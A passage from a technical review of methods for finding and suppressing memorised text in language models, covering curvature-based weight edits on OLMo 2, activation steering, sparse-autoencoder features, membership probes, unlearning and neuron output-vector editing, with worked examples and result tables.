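Keeping 80 per cent of the mass therefore keeps two of the four pairs, and keeping 60 per cent would keep only the first. To remove the other pairs, Merullo and colleagues rewrite the weight matrix W in terms of the eigenvectors, where the coefficient for a pair is C = uᵀWv. They multiply the coefficients by a mask of ones and zeros, then convert the result back to ordinary weights. The mask does not depend on the size of the coefficients, so the edit would delete the third pair even if its coefficient were 5 and the others were 1 or 2.

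Other researchers use flat directions to add information with little harm to the rest of the model. *CrispEdit* (2026) projects the gradients for new edits into low-curvature directions found with K-FAC. *CurvDelta* (2026) is stricter and uses only directions whose eigenvalues are small on both sides. In the example, it would use the pair with mass 1 but not the pair with mass 3, whose activation eigenvalue is large.

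### How memorised text activates flat and sharp directions

Before editing anything, Merullo and colleagues compared how strongly memorised and other text activated different parts of the weights. They counted a passage as memorised if OLMo 2 7B correctly predicted its next 48 tokens when given 64. For this comparison they used only the input side, projecting the vectors entering the MLP onto the eigenvectors of A.

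At layer 22 of 32, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1 per cent more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26 per cent more strongly to other text. Across the groups in between, the relative response to memorised text decreased as the directions got sharper, so the difference doesn't depend on where the researchers divided the groups.

They repeated the comparison with singular value decomposition (SVD) of the same weight matrices, which needs no text because a singular value reflects only how large the weights are along a direction. Curvature reflects how much the direction matters across many texts. Miyashita used SVD of the unembedding matrix to group tokens, not to look for passages. The singular directions separated the two kinds of text well at the last layer and around layer 20, though around layer 20 they did so only in the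 gate matrix. At the last layer, the strongest tenth of directions responded 26 per cent more to memorised text, the opposite of the pattern at layer 22, but the difference didn't rise or fall steadily with strength across the groups.

The last-layer result does not necessarily favour late storage, because large weights in that layer may respond to any confident prediction, whether or not the text was memorised. The result could also depend on the type of text, because many of the memorised examples are lists, web-page boilerplate or descriptions of HTML tags.

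Merullo and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, which classifies images, with random labels on 10 per cent of its images. This comparison was cleaner because the memorised images didn't differ systematically from the others. In the last layer, the sharpest tenth of directions responded more than twice as strongly to correctly labelled images as to memorised ones. The singular directions showed no such pattern. This makes it more likely that curvature is related to memorisation itself, at least for wrong labels.

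### Removing the flat directions from OLMo 2

For the main edit, Merullo and colleagues kept 60 per cent of the curvature mass in the gate and up matrices of layers 23, 24 and 25. They compared the result with *BalancedSubnet* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024, *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*), a method that uses examples of memorised text to choose which individual weights to remove.

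BalancedSubnet gives every weight a score and leaves the weight's value unchanged. At each step it switches off the highest-scoring weights, measures the loss and adjusts the scores to minimise

b · L_other − (1 − b) · L_memorised

The first term preserves the model's performance on ordinary text, and the second rewards a high loss on the memorised passages. In Pythia-6.9B, the method reduced the share of test passages that the model reproduced from 89.3 to 6.5 per cent and raised perplexity from 19.5 to 22.7. In Pythia-2.8B, a version without the first term left about as many passages memorised as the full method did, but it raised perplexity from 22.0 to 30.1 rather than to 23.0.

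For OLMo 2, Merullo and colleagues trained BalancedSubnet on 500 memorised web passages. They tested all the edits on 500 others and on 512 historical quotations, where the model had to supply the last eight tokens. The table gives the percentage reproduced exactly:

| Edit to OLMo 2 7B | Web passages | Quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
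| K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |

The K-FAC edit raised perplexity by 20 per cent, so it also made ordinary predictions noticeably worse. Exact matching over 48 tokens magnifies small errors, which probably explains some of the drop on web passages. The quotations are better evidence because they are short. If errors were independent, the model would have to get about one token in five wrong for its score on them to fall to 16.1 per cent. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more but left 60 per cent of the quotations intact, so a general loss of quality probably doesn't fully explain the K-FAC result.

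The two methods also failed differently. After BalancedSubnet, the model often answered a memorised prompt by repeating the word "measure", and sometimes did so after ordinary prompts too. A model that produces nonsense satisfies the training objective, because it has a high loss on the memorised text, but this is weak evidence that the method had isolated that text. After the K-FAC edit, most continuations were fluent but wrong. The opening of the US Constitution survived every edit, perhaps because it is so widely quoted that it no longer depends on rarely used directions.

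BalancedSubnet was better by some measures. After this edit, the model's ranking of likely next tokens on ordinary text stayed closer to the original model's (0.97, against 0.91 for K-FAC, where 1 means no change). BalancedSubnet also gave the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 the lowest perplexity of the three edits (25.41, against 26.53 for K-FAC), but the model still reproduced 57 per cent of the quotations.

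Probably none of the edits erased the passages. After the K-FAC edit, the average exact match was 6.6 tokens with the original prompts and 13.3 when the researchers tried shifted versions of each prompt, as Huang and colleagues had done. For BalancedSubnet, the averages were 4.6 and 9.8. Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring memorised text back.

The SVD result is the hardest for the curvature account to explain. The SVD edit pruned half of the singular directions from the gate matrix of layer 21 and the weakest 0.5 per cent from the up and down matrices. It did almost as well as K-FAC on the quotations, gave slightly lower perplexity and needed no curvature measurements. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the strongest singular directions happen to line up with the main input directions, but they didn't test this directly. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the smaller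 model, where 27.7 per cent of quotations survived, compared with 39.6 per cent after SVD. On the vision transformer, both edits cut the share of memorised wrong labels from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, but K-FAC did better at restoring the true labels. The model gave the true label for 66.5 per cent of the mislabelled images after K-FAC, compared with 58.9 per cent after SVD.

### Effects on arithmetic, facts and reasoning

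If the flat directions held only memorised passages, removing them should have left other abilities alone. The effects on OLMo 2 7B varied widely between tests (scores out of 100):

| Test | Unedited | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Trivia with a source article | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Computer science questions | 26.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
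| Mathematics questions | 23.4 | 15.8 | 22.6 |
| School word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

On the main logical reasoning tests, the edited model kept 95 to 106 per cent of its original score. It kept 74 to 86 per cent on recalling facts and 66 to 74 per cent on mathematics. Two comparisons largely rule out the possibility that some of this variation arose because some test formats are less sensitive to damage than others. The computer science and mathematics questions come from the same benchmark, and only the mathematics score fell. The two trivia tests differ mainly in whether the prompt contains the answer, and the model's score fell far more when it had to answer from memory.

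In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before until the last step, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorised individual sums, or exact calculation may need directions that little other text uses. Their results don't show which is right, but it would help to compare sums that are common in the training data with equally hard sums that are absent from it.

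The results on facts suggest that curvature mainly separates common content from rare content. Accuracy on frequent types of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78 per cent. The ordering by frequency is rough because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. The results still fit the averaging argument, in which a direction is flat if few texts depend on it, regardless of what it does for those texts. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, the company where Merullo and colleagues did the work, likewise links low curvature to memorised content and "other rarely-used patterns". The spectrum "from memorization to reasoning" in the paper's title may therefore partly reflect how common the content is.

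BalancedSubnet harmed factual recall and arithmetic much less, so a model can keep these abilities when known passages are suppressed. But it also left far more of the unseen quotations intact. It isn't clear whether an edit could remove memorised text as broadly as K-FAC did without harming the recall of rare facts.

### What the search over layers says about late layers

The curvature calculation needs no examples of memorised text, but Merullo and colleagues used known memorised passages to choose the layers and how much of the curvature mass to keep. They tried early, middle and deep layers, alone and in groups of up to three, and kept between 60 and 90 per cent of the mass. Layers 23 to 25 gave the best balance between suppressing recitation and preserving general performance.

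That result is useful to anyone who wants to stop a model reciting, but it is weak evidence that those layers store the text. As in Menta and colleagues' bypass experiments, an early layer could hold more of the text and still not be selected by the search, because editing it would do more harm to everything else the model does. The paper also doesn't report how much worse edits to the other layers performed in OLMo 2. To compare depths fairly, researchers could edit each layer until perplexity had risen by the same amount, then count the passages the model could still recite.

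The edits that worked best were not all in late layers. In OLMo 2 7B, the best edit began just before the last quarter of the model (layers 24 to 31, counting from 0) and left the last six layers unchanged. The best SVD edit was earlier still, at layer 21. In the vision transformer, the best combination was the first and last of 12 layers. Goodfire claims that much memorised text occupies the same part of the curvature spectrum, but not that it belongs to any particular layer.

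Another reason for caution is that memorised content can be easiest to separate in early or middle layers, as Bernstein and colleagues found in tiny models. In their image classifiers, keeping only the 45 sharpest directions of the first layer preserved nearly all the accuracy on ordinary images, but accuracy on memorised noise images fell below 30 per cent. In the last layer, no cut-off separated the two kinds of image. In a three-block transformer trained on small regression problems, the second block's MLP was the only layer where the edit both reduced memorisation and improved performance on new problems.

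The layers that look best can also depend on the text or images used to measure curvature. Bernstein and colleagues could separate wrong labels from correct ones well in one of the classifiers' later layers when they measured curvature on clean examples only, but less well when they included the mislabelled ones. Merullo and colleagues drew their sample from OLMo 2's training mix, which may contain some of the memorised text, so different layers might have looked best with a different sample.

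The main edit also changed only the gate and up matrices. This altered how strongly the neurons in layers 23 to 25 fired on a given text, but they kept their output vectors, so each could still promote the same tokens as before. The recitation therefore depended on activating the right combination of neurons, which the edit disrupted.

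## Activation subspaces fitted to memorised text, and what removing them does

Researchers can change a model's hidden states while it runs, ideally only where it is reciting memorised text, whereas editing a weight matrix affects how the model handles every text. They fit one or more directions to the hidden states of memorised text, then remove or weaken those directions. This can greatly reduce recitation, but it usually makes other output somewhat worse. It also gives weaker evidence than weight editing about where the text is stored, because a direction can identify memorised text well and still have little to do with producing it.

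### Tokens that depend on having seen the passage

Zhang and colleagues based their method, *Gated Subspace Steering*, on the comparison in their phone-number example. They define ωₜ as the model's log-probability for the token at position t minus that of the less exposed reference model. They measured ω at 1.72 million positions across twelve combinations of model and dataset. The top tenth of positions accounted for between 30 and 89 per cent of the total positive signal, where an even spread would give 10 per cent. Between 47 and 94 per cent of positions had a positive value, but many of these values were small.

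To check that ω reflects exposure, the researchers compared models trained with and without particular sequences. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5. Scores from a pair of Pythia-2.8B models had an AUROC of 0.95 for identifying the tokens that Pythia-6.9B learned most from exposure, compared with 0.48 for the model's own confidence.

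The choice of reference still matters. For Pythia-2.8B, the reference was the same model after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. This checkpoint has learned far less about English and code in general, so a positive ω can also reflect ordinary learning, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It may also have begun to memorise the passages, since Eichin and colleagues found early signs of memorisation in Pythia-1B by step 1,000.

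### A probe, a steer and a gate

The method needs one direction that recognises a high-signal position and another that changes the prediction there. Zhang and colleagues call these the probe, u, and the steer, v. They record the hidden state h at each position with a positive ω, along with the gradient g of the average log-probability of the high-signal tokens. They combine the two in a matrix:

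M = Σ hₜgₜᵀ

Subtracting β(u·h)v from each of these hidden states lowers the average log-probability by roughly β·uᵀMv, so the best pair makes uᵀMv large. In that pair, the probe u responds strongly at high-signal positions, and subtracting the steer v lowers the tokens' probability there.

On its own, this would favour probes that respond strongly to all text. The researchers correct for that by *whitening*, which rescales each direction by its typical size at the remaining, low-signal positions. Suppose one direction contributes 20 to the matrix and has a typical background size of 10, while another contributes 5 and has a background size of 1. The first scores higher before whitening, but the second scores higher afterwards, by 5 to 2. The researchers write the background average of hhᵀ, plus a small constant on the diagonal, as LLᵀ, and apply singular value decomposition to L⁻¹M. The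 leading left singular vectors, converted back to the original scale, are the probes, and the right singular vectors are the steers.

While the model generates text, a gate compares the probe's response with a threshold ε:

h′ = h − β(u·h)v if |u·h| > ε, and h′ = h otherwise

In the example with milk, wine and water, we let the probe read the third coordinate, which has no direct effect on any token, and let the steer point along the first. We set ε to 2 and β to 0.5, and ignore normalisation. The hidden state (2, 0, 3) has a probe response of 3, which exceeds ε, so the gate opens and subtracts 1.5 from the first coordinate. The probability of milk drops from 0.79 to 0.45. The hidden state (2, 0, 1) has a response of 1, which is below ε, so it stays unchanged.

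Zhang and colleagues prove that the whitened directions are the best possible for the first-order estimate without the gate. But they used those directions mainly on TinyMem, a set of small models built to test such methods. For Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, they took the leading pair of singular vectors from the difference between the high-signal and low-signal matrices, without whitening. Their proof therefore doesn't cover the steering results on these larger models, where the "subspace" is a single probe and a single steer.

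### How much recitation the steering removes

Steering cut the share of test passages that Pythia-6.9B reproduced exactly from 89.3 to 7.0 per cent, but it also raised perplexity from 19.5 to 29.2. In Pythia-2.8B, the share fell from 52.9 to 6.9 per cent and perplexity rose from 21.8 to 28.3. General damage to the model could account for some of the drop, because the model had to match all 40 tokens of a passage, and random errors on about one token in sixteen would be enough to produce the drop in the larger model.

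The comparison with other methods is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues report that Pythia-6.9B still reproduced 86.7 per cent of the passages after BalancedSubnet switched off selected weights. Sakarvadia and colleagues' own figure, from almost identical starting values, was 6.5 per cent. In Sakarvadia and colleagues' results, BalancedSubnet suppresses recitation slightly better than the steering does and harms the model much less.

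Later tests on Pythia-2.8B suggest that most of the harm steering did to ordinary text came from the probe's false alarms. Steering cut the share of memorised passages whose first 20 generated tokens were correct from 66.5 to 14.2 per cent, and raised perplexity from 22.4 to 24.9. The gate opened at least once in 97 per cent of the memorised sequences, but also in 78 per cent of ordinary ones. A related test allowed corrections only at positions where the model was actually reciting. Exact reproduction was then 9.7 per cent, close to the 8.5 per cent with the normal gate, and perplexity on ordinary text returned almost to its original level.

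Requiring the probe to exceed its threshold at two positions in a row reduced those false alarms. The gate then opened in 50 per cent of ordinary sequences, and the model still reproduced 17.5 per cent of the memorised passages. Gating worked less well in Qwen2.5-7B after further training on school mathematics problems. With the single-position gate, exact reproduction of 30-token answers fell from 99.7 to 53.8 per cent, but accuracy on new questions that the model had been answering correctly also fell, from 98.2 to 77.7 per cent. The two-position gate restored most of the accuracy, but the model still reproduced 84.8 per cent of the answers.

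Text was harder to suppress when it was repeated more often in training. Zhang and colleagues added fictional customer records to the training data. When each record appeared three times, strong steering reduced the share of records that a prompt could extract in full, from 77 to 1 per cent, but accuracy on mathematics questions also fell, from 61 to 22 per cent. When each record appeared eight times, 84 per cent could still be extracted. The direction that suppresses text repeated a few times may therefore be wrong or too weak for text repeated more often.

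Inexact copying can also increase as exact copying falls. At the weakest setting in one test on Pythia-2.8B, exact reproduction fell from 53.5 to 24.8 per cent, while the share of outputs that were close in meaning but not identical rose from 30.7 to 35.6 per cent. Steering does not change the weights, so switching it off restores the original behaviour.

### Detection, cause and the choice of layer

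Using four directions, the whitened probes separated memorised sequences from others with an AUROC of 0.90 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.78 in Qwen3-0.6B. With eight, the scores rose to 0.93 and 0.81. Refitting on different subsets of the training data gave nearly the same probe each time (average cosine similarity 0.999) and a fairly similar steer (0.943). Zhang and colleagues warn that this stability doesn't establish that the subspace is causal for memorisation, or that it transfers to other kinds of text. A direction that tracked confidence or formatting would be just as stable if the memorised examples shared those features.

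The best evidence that the fitted directions matter comes from changing the positions used to fit them. One TinyMem arithmetic model reproduced 35 per cent of its memorised sequences before steering. Steering with directions fitted to high-signal positions reduced this to zero, while directions fitted to random positions reduced it to 18 per cent and those fitted to low-signal positions left it at 35 per cent. Selecting positions by ω therefore helps find a direction that affects recitation. A single probe and steer can weaken recitation of many different passages, so the steer is more likely to reduce something those passages share, such as the model's confidence in its top token, than to remove text contained in the direction.

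The main Pythia experiments applied the steering at layer 18 of 32, and the later ones on Pythia-2.8B applied it at layer 22. Both layers come before the last quarter of the model. The Qwen2.5-7B experiments used layer 21 of 28, around the start of the last quarter. The side effects were smaller at layer 22 than at layer 18, but the two sets of experiments used different passages and different scoring, so they don't show that the later layer is better.

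The probe's accuracy also can't settle the choice of layer. Detection needs a layer where memorised and other text differ clearly, but for suppression, changing the hidden state at that layer must also alter the recited words and leave other predictions alone. In the example above, the third coordinate could identify the memorised phrase perfectly, but deleting that coordinate from the last hidden state would leave the logits unchanged. A correction at an early layer may instead affect too much and harm other abilities. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose the layer by directly testing how well the correction suppresses recitation and how much it harms other abilities.

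### Features for copyrighted text

Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025), in *SCOPE*, took a broader target and looked for directions that respond to copyrighted writing in general. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. For every feature i, they estimated the probability that its activation z is higher on a random passage from their copyrighted collection than on a random general one:

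Q(i) = Pr[zᵢ(copyrighted) > zᵢ(general)]

A score of 0.5 means no preference. They kept the 1,000 features with the highest scores and, during generation, set any that exceeded a threshold to zero. They then converted the features back into a hidden state and added the part of the original that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct, so that its errors wouldn't affect the output.

The method's score is its win rate, the chance that its output resembles the source passage less than a randomly chosen rival method's output does. On book passages, the win rate was 70.9 per cent for Gemma-2-9B, up from 6.8 per cent with no protection, and 68.5 per cent for Llama-3-8B, up from 8.7 per cent. The best rival reached about 63 per cent on both models. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.6 points for Gemma and 0.4 points for Llama.

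Doubling the features had the opposite effect. The win rate on books fell from 8.7 to 4.1 per cent, which means the output resembled the source passages more closely. These opposite effects are good evidence that the features influence how closely a model follows a source passage. However, a win rate depends on the rival methods and doesn't measure how many passages a model reproduced word for word.

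The features may also reflect kinds of writing more than memory. Zhang, Hu and Wan found that they corresponded to things such as character dialogue and plot transitions. A model that loses its dialogue features will write continuations less like a novel, whether or not it has memorised that novel. The researchers argue against this explanation because results on unseen text from the same fields barely changed. But those tasks were answering questions about news articles and summarising books, which don't require a model to write dialogue. Unseen novels in a similar style would be a better control, because features that respond only to memorised text should not activate on them.

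### Directions linked to training membership

A passage can be in a model's training data, which is called *membership*, without the model being able to recite it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for signs of membership. They asked nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to generate text with and without a Wikipedia passage in the prompt, and subtracted one hidden state from the other at each layer. They took the direction along which these differences varied most and measured each difference along it.

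A classifier using these measurements separated passages written before March 2017, which the models had probably seen, from passages written after February 2018. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.95, while measures based on the text's probability scored at most 0.60. The most informative layer was layer 10 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, 18 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, so it was a late layer only in Llama.

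Yu and colleagues also multiplied the main directions by the unembedding matrix. In early layers, the top tokens were word fragments. In late layers, they included "Unfortunately" and "regret" for Qwen, and "specific" and "exact" for Mistral. Qwen's words suggest hedging or apology, but they don't establish that the model detects whether a passage was in its training data and becomes more likely to hedge if it wasn't.

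The method doesn't support that conclusion, because the researchers chose these directions without using the membership labels. They chose the directions along which the change in hidden state from adding a passage varies most, whether or not the model was trained on it. In Mistral, the fifth such direction separated the two groups better than the first, with an AUROC higher by 0.138. The hedging words may therefore describe how Qwen responds to having a document in its prompt. Yu and colleagues also computed the direction that separates the group averages, which classified passages better. Projecting that direction onto the vocabulary would be more relevant.

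Dates are also a problem, because the newer passages can mention people and events that the older ones can't, and matching the two groups by topic doesn't remove that difference. On another benchmark, made from Wikipedia text in the Pile, the method did no better than chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to differences in where the two groups came from, but such differences would normally make the groups easier to separate. They say that membership is only a stand-in for recall. A model can take the words from the prompt even when the passage is in its training data.

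### Recall questions and verbatim text

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, use "memorisation" in yet another sense. They mean a failure to apply what a model knows to unfamiliar problems. They collected questions that call for reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", and questions that call for a fact, such as the capital of the United States. At each layer they computed

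r = (average h on reasoning questions) − (average h on fact questions)

from the hidden state just before the answer begins. Questions of the two types fell mostly on opposite sides along r, especially in the middle layers, in all eight models tested. Programming questions, which need both knowledge and reasoning, fell near the boundary. Adding a multiple of r while the model worked improved its answers to reasoning questions, and subtracting one improved its answers to fact questions.

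This is evidence that the direction affects how a model handles questions, but it isn't a direction for verbatim text. The model can state the capital of the United States in words that match no training passage, and a memorised software licence doesn't answer a question. The curvature-based weight edit that suppressed recitation in OLMo 2 also harmed arithmetic and factual recall, which belong at opposite ends of r.

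Even for questions, the direction may partly reflect wording. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00, but a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 0.99. Nabi calls the factual questions "factual recall" and avoids treating them as memorisation, because a model may answer a factual question in several ways.

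Nabi then compared this model with a version that someone else had trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics. A single direction could still separate the questions perfectly, but its cosine similarity to the old direction averaged only about 0.45 across layers. If directions for memorised text move in the same way, a probe or steering vector fitted before further training may point the wrong way afterwards, even though the information it used is still in the model.

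### Removing directions from one layer

Steering weakens a direction only while it is applied. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studies a permanent version called a *projection edit*. At one layer, the edit finds the k directions in which the hidden vectors for the data to be forgotten differ most from those for the data to be kept, relative to the normal spread of the kept data. It then removes these directions by changing the layer's weights, without further training.

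Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a guarantee about what a linear probe can read at the edited layer. If t measures the gap between the two groups' averages that is left after the edit, the probe can explain at most a share

t / (1 + t)

of the variation in group membership. For t = 0.25 the limit is a fifth, and if the edit closes the gap completely it is zero. The proof assumes that the edit uses the exact spread of the kept data. The edits in most of the experiments included a small adjustment for numerical stability, so the guarantee doesn't formally apply to them.

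The guarantee also doesn't extend to other layers, and a later layer can make hidden information readable again. Suppose the forgotten examples are at +1 and −1 equally often on one coordinate, and the kept examples are at 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe can't separate them. If the next layer computes the coordinate's absolute value, the values become 1 and 0, and a linear probe separates them perfectly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found this kind of recovery when they removed the digit 3 from a small image classifier. A linear probe explained 1.4 per cent of the variation at the edited layer and 46 per cent one layer later.

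They also removed a *backdoor*, a hidden pattern that makes a classifier give an answer chosen by an attacker. When a tenth of the attacker's training images were known, an edit cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5 and 7.8 per cent, depending on the type of pattern. But when the edit was to the last layer, the vectors just before it still carried the pattern. A single training step on 120 clean images and eight containing the pattern brought the success rate back to between 76 and 100 per cent. In a clean network, the success rate after the same step was 1 to 2 per cent.

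Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but the warning probably applies to late-layer edits in transformers as well. If an early layer has written information about a passage to the residual stream, removing a direction in a later layer leaves that step intact. Attention can also bring back information from positions the edit misses.

If the data to be forgotten are a random sample of the data to be kept, the two groups have no real difference, and the edit removes directions that reflect only noise. An edit for memorised passages therefore needs some property that distinguishes them from similar text. A model that never saw the forgotten data may still partly separate them from the rest, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues use models retrained without those data as the target for each layer, instead of expecting the probe to fail.

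### What probes still read after unlearning

*Unlearning* methods try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen particular data. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested whether hidden states still distinguish memorised passages after such methods have stopped the model from reproducing them. They wrote a paraphrase of each passage in the same style. In the opening of the MIT software licence, for example, "Permission is hereby granted" became "Permission is explicitly denied". They trained a linear probe to tell originals from paraphrases, then tested it on a passage left out of training, where a probe that had only learned the words of the other passages should fail.

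Subtracting the probe's accuracy at telling one set of paraphrases from another left an average gap of 0.35 across the layers of Pythia-70M, 0.19 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 in Mistral-7B. Some of this had nothing to do with memory, because a Pythia-70M with random weights, which can't have memorised anything, had an average gap of 0.19, compared with 0.32 for the trained model on the same seven passages. The gap peaked in the first layer of the random model and in the fourth of six layers in the trained one, so training clearly contributed to the trained model's gap.

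Rupa and Andy then removed the probe's direction from the hidden state after the fourth layer. The gap there fell from 0.64 to 0.16 and partly recovered by the last layer. The log-probability of the memorised text fell by only 0.05 to 0.12 per token, so the model kept reproducing it. They conclude that the direction that identifies memorised text is separate from whatever produces it. This seems right for greedy decoding, although under random sampling the same change would make a 32-token passage between five and forty times less likely. We should also expect this separation, because one direction carrying a yes-or-no signal can mark many passages as familiar but can't encode the different words that follow in each.

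The table gives results for several unlearning methods on Pythia-70M. The second column is the fall in the average log-probability of the memorised text, and the last column is the accuracy of a new probe at the final layer.

| Method | Fall per token | Perplexity on other text | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 | 0.929 |
| Gradient ascent (training against the passages) | 62.22 | 10,199 | 0.929 |
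| Negative preference optimisation (a more stable variant) | 18.99 | 491 | 0.929 |
| Representation misdirection (disrupting hidden states) | 0.02 | 285 | 0.857 |
| Refusal tuning (training the model to decline) | 1.05 | 241 | 0.929 |
| Probe-geometry alignment | 3.25 | 216 | 1.000 |

Rupa and Andy take this as evidence that changing a model's output doesn't remove what it has encoded. The pattern is suggestive, but the test is small. An accuracy of 0.929 is 13 out of 14, which is what one mistake on seven passages and their paraphrases would give. When the researchers shuffled the labels, about one run in twenty reached 0.929 at the best of five layers. The scores in the table are for one layer chosen in advance, so chance should produce scores that high less often, but it remains a concern. Gradient ascent is also an unusual case because it left the model hardly able to predict text. The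 probe may still work there for the same reason that it partly works in a model with random weights.

The last row is Rupa and Andy's own method, which trains the model to shrink the difference between originals and paraphrases along the probe's direction. It suppressed the passages with less damage than the other methods that had much effect. The new probe then got every label wrong, so reversing its answers gives perfect accuracy. The table therefore uses the higher of accuracy and one minus accuracy, since an auditor could mistake an accuracy of zero for complete erasure. By this measure, the training reversed the signal without removing it.

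The paper's strongest evidence comes from a small transformer that had memorised nine made-up secrets, because it could be compared with a second model that had never learned them. After the first model was trained to imitate the second, its probability of giving the secrets fell to about 0.00003, and it predicted other text almost as well as the second model did. A probe of the first model could still identify the memorised text with an accuracy of 0.922, compared with 0.661 at the second model's best layer.

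## Editing what late neurons write to the vocabulary

The curvature edit to OLMo 2 changed how strongly neurons fired without changing their output vectors. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, instead changed the output vectors of a few neurons, mostly in the last quarter of OLMo-7B, and kept the activation weights the same. After about five changes per passage, they could no longer recover roughly three quarters of the passages they tested. Editing late neurons can therefore block recall of a memorised passage, but this is weak evidence that those neurons stored it.

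### Zeroing a neuron or reversing it

Zeroing a neuron to suppress a word removes everything the neuron adds to the hidden state, including its effect on any unrelated words in its vocabulary projection. Other parts of the model may still raise that word's score.

In the example with milk, wine and water, a neuron that added (1, 0) raised the probability of milk from 0.58 to 0.79. Zeroing the neuron brings the probability back to 0.58, so milk still ranks first. Changing its output vector to (−2, 0) gives a hidden state of (−1, 0) and logits of −2, −1 and −1, which lowers the probability of milk to about 0.16. The neuron still fires on the same texts, so this change also makes milk less likely in every other sentence where the neuron is active.

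### How Output Vector Editing works

Hakimi and colleagues searched 10 million sentences of OLMo's training data for 20-token continuations that the model could reproduce from the preceding text. A quick screen, which supplied the correct earlier tokens at every step, found 6,831 candidates. When the model had to generate all 20 tokens by itself, only 634 scored at least 0.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap in runs of one to four tokens. The model reproduced 336 of those 634 exactly. The researchers did not compare these results with unseen text, so some of the 634 may be predictable rather than memorised.

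To edit a passage, the method first picks a position in the continuation where the next token isn't a very common word, a punctuation mark or a single letter. That token, t, is the target. For each layer, it takes the MLP's output m at that position and computes

score = (uₜ·m) / maxᵢ(uᵢ·m)

where uᵢ is the unembedding vector of token i. A score of 1 means that the MLP's output favours the target over every other token. The method keeps up to five layers with scores above 0.2. In each of these it takes the five neurons whose contributions are closest to the hidden state after the MLP. It then discards any neuron unless the target is among the 50 tokens that the neuron's output vector raises most or the 50 that it lowers most.

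The ideal edit would change a neuron's effect on the target by some amount δ and leave its effect on every other token alone. No such edit normally exists, because OLMo-7B has 50,304 unembedding vectors in only 4,096 dimensions. The method therefore looks for the change Δw that comes closest, by minimising

‖WΔw − δeₜ‖²

Here W is the unembedding matrix with one row per token, and eₜ is a list with a one for the target and zeros for all other tokens. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution is

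Δw = δ(WᵀW)⁻¹uₜ

### The fraction of the change that is achieved

The update achieves only a fraction of the requested change in the target's score:

c = uₜᵀ(WᵀW)⁻¹uₜ

The fraction c lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the token and the unembedding matrix. If ten tokens had identical vectors, along a direction that no other token used, lowering one would lower all ten. The best compromise would be to lower each by a tenth of the requested amount, so c would be 0.1. In OLMo-7B, rare tokens tended to have low values of c, which makes sense if training leaves their vectors close together.

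Hakimi and colleagues used a strength of 20, which means that they asked each neuron to push against the target 20 times as hard as it had pushed for it. Going from 1 to −20 is a change of −21, so the neuron's new push is

new push = (1 − 21c) × old push

For a token with c = 0.03, the factor is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37, so the neuron still promotes the token, but at 37 per cent of its original strength. For a token with c = 0.20, the factor is 1 − 4.2 = −3.2, so the neuron now suppresses the token 3.2 times as strongly as it used to promote it. The effect changes sign at c = 1/21, or about 0.048. These figures cover only the neuron's direct effect and ignore normalisation and later layers.

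The results fit the formula. When the researchers edited one position per passage, they still recovered all 28 passages with a typical c below 0.05, but only 43 per cent of the 256 passages with a c of at least 0.20. The passages also differed in other ways, so c may not explain the whole difference.

The choice of position therefore strongly affects the result. With at most five updates at a single position, 64 per cent of passages remained recoverable when the method chose the first suitable token, 81 per cent when it chose the rarest, and 50 per cent when it chose the position with the largest predicted drop in the target's score relative to the size of the weight change. The main version of the method uses this last criterion repeatedly. It edits one position, recalculates the predicted drop at the others, and continues until it has used up a fixed budget of updates.

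### How REVS works

In *REVS*, Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024) edit neurons' output vectors to stop models revealing email addresses, web addresses and social security numbers. For each item, they target only the two rarest tokens, because someone trying to recover an address needs all of it. In every layer, they check how highly the target token ranks when the MLP's output is projected onto the vocabulary. If it ranks too high, they take the most active neurons (the top 100 in GPT-J-6B) and edit those that favour the token most. They stop when the token has dropped far enough or when they reach the maximum number of edited neurons (30 per layer in GPT-J).

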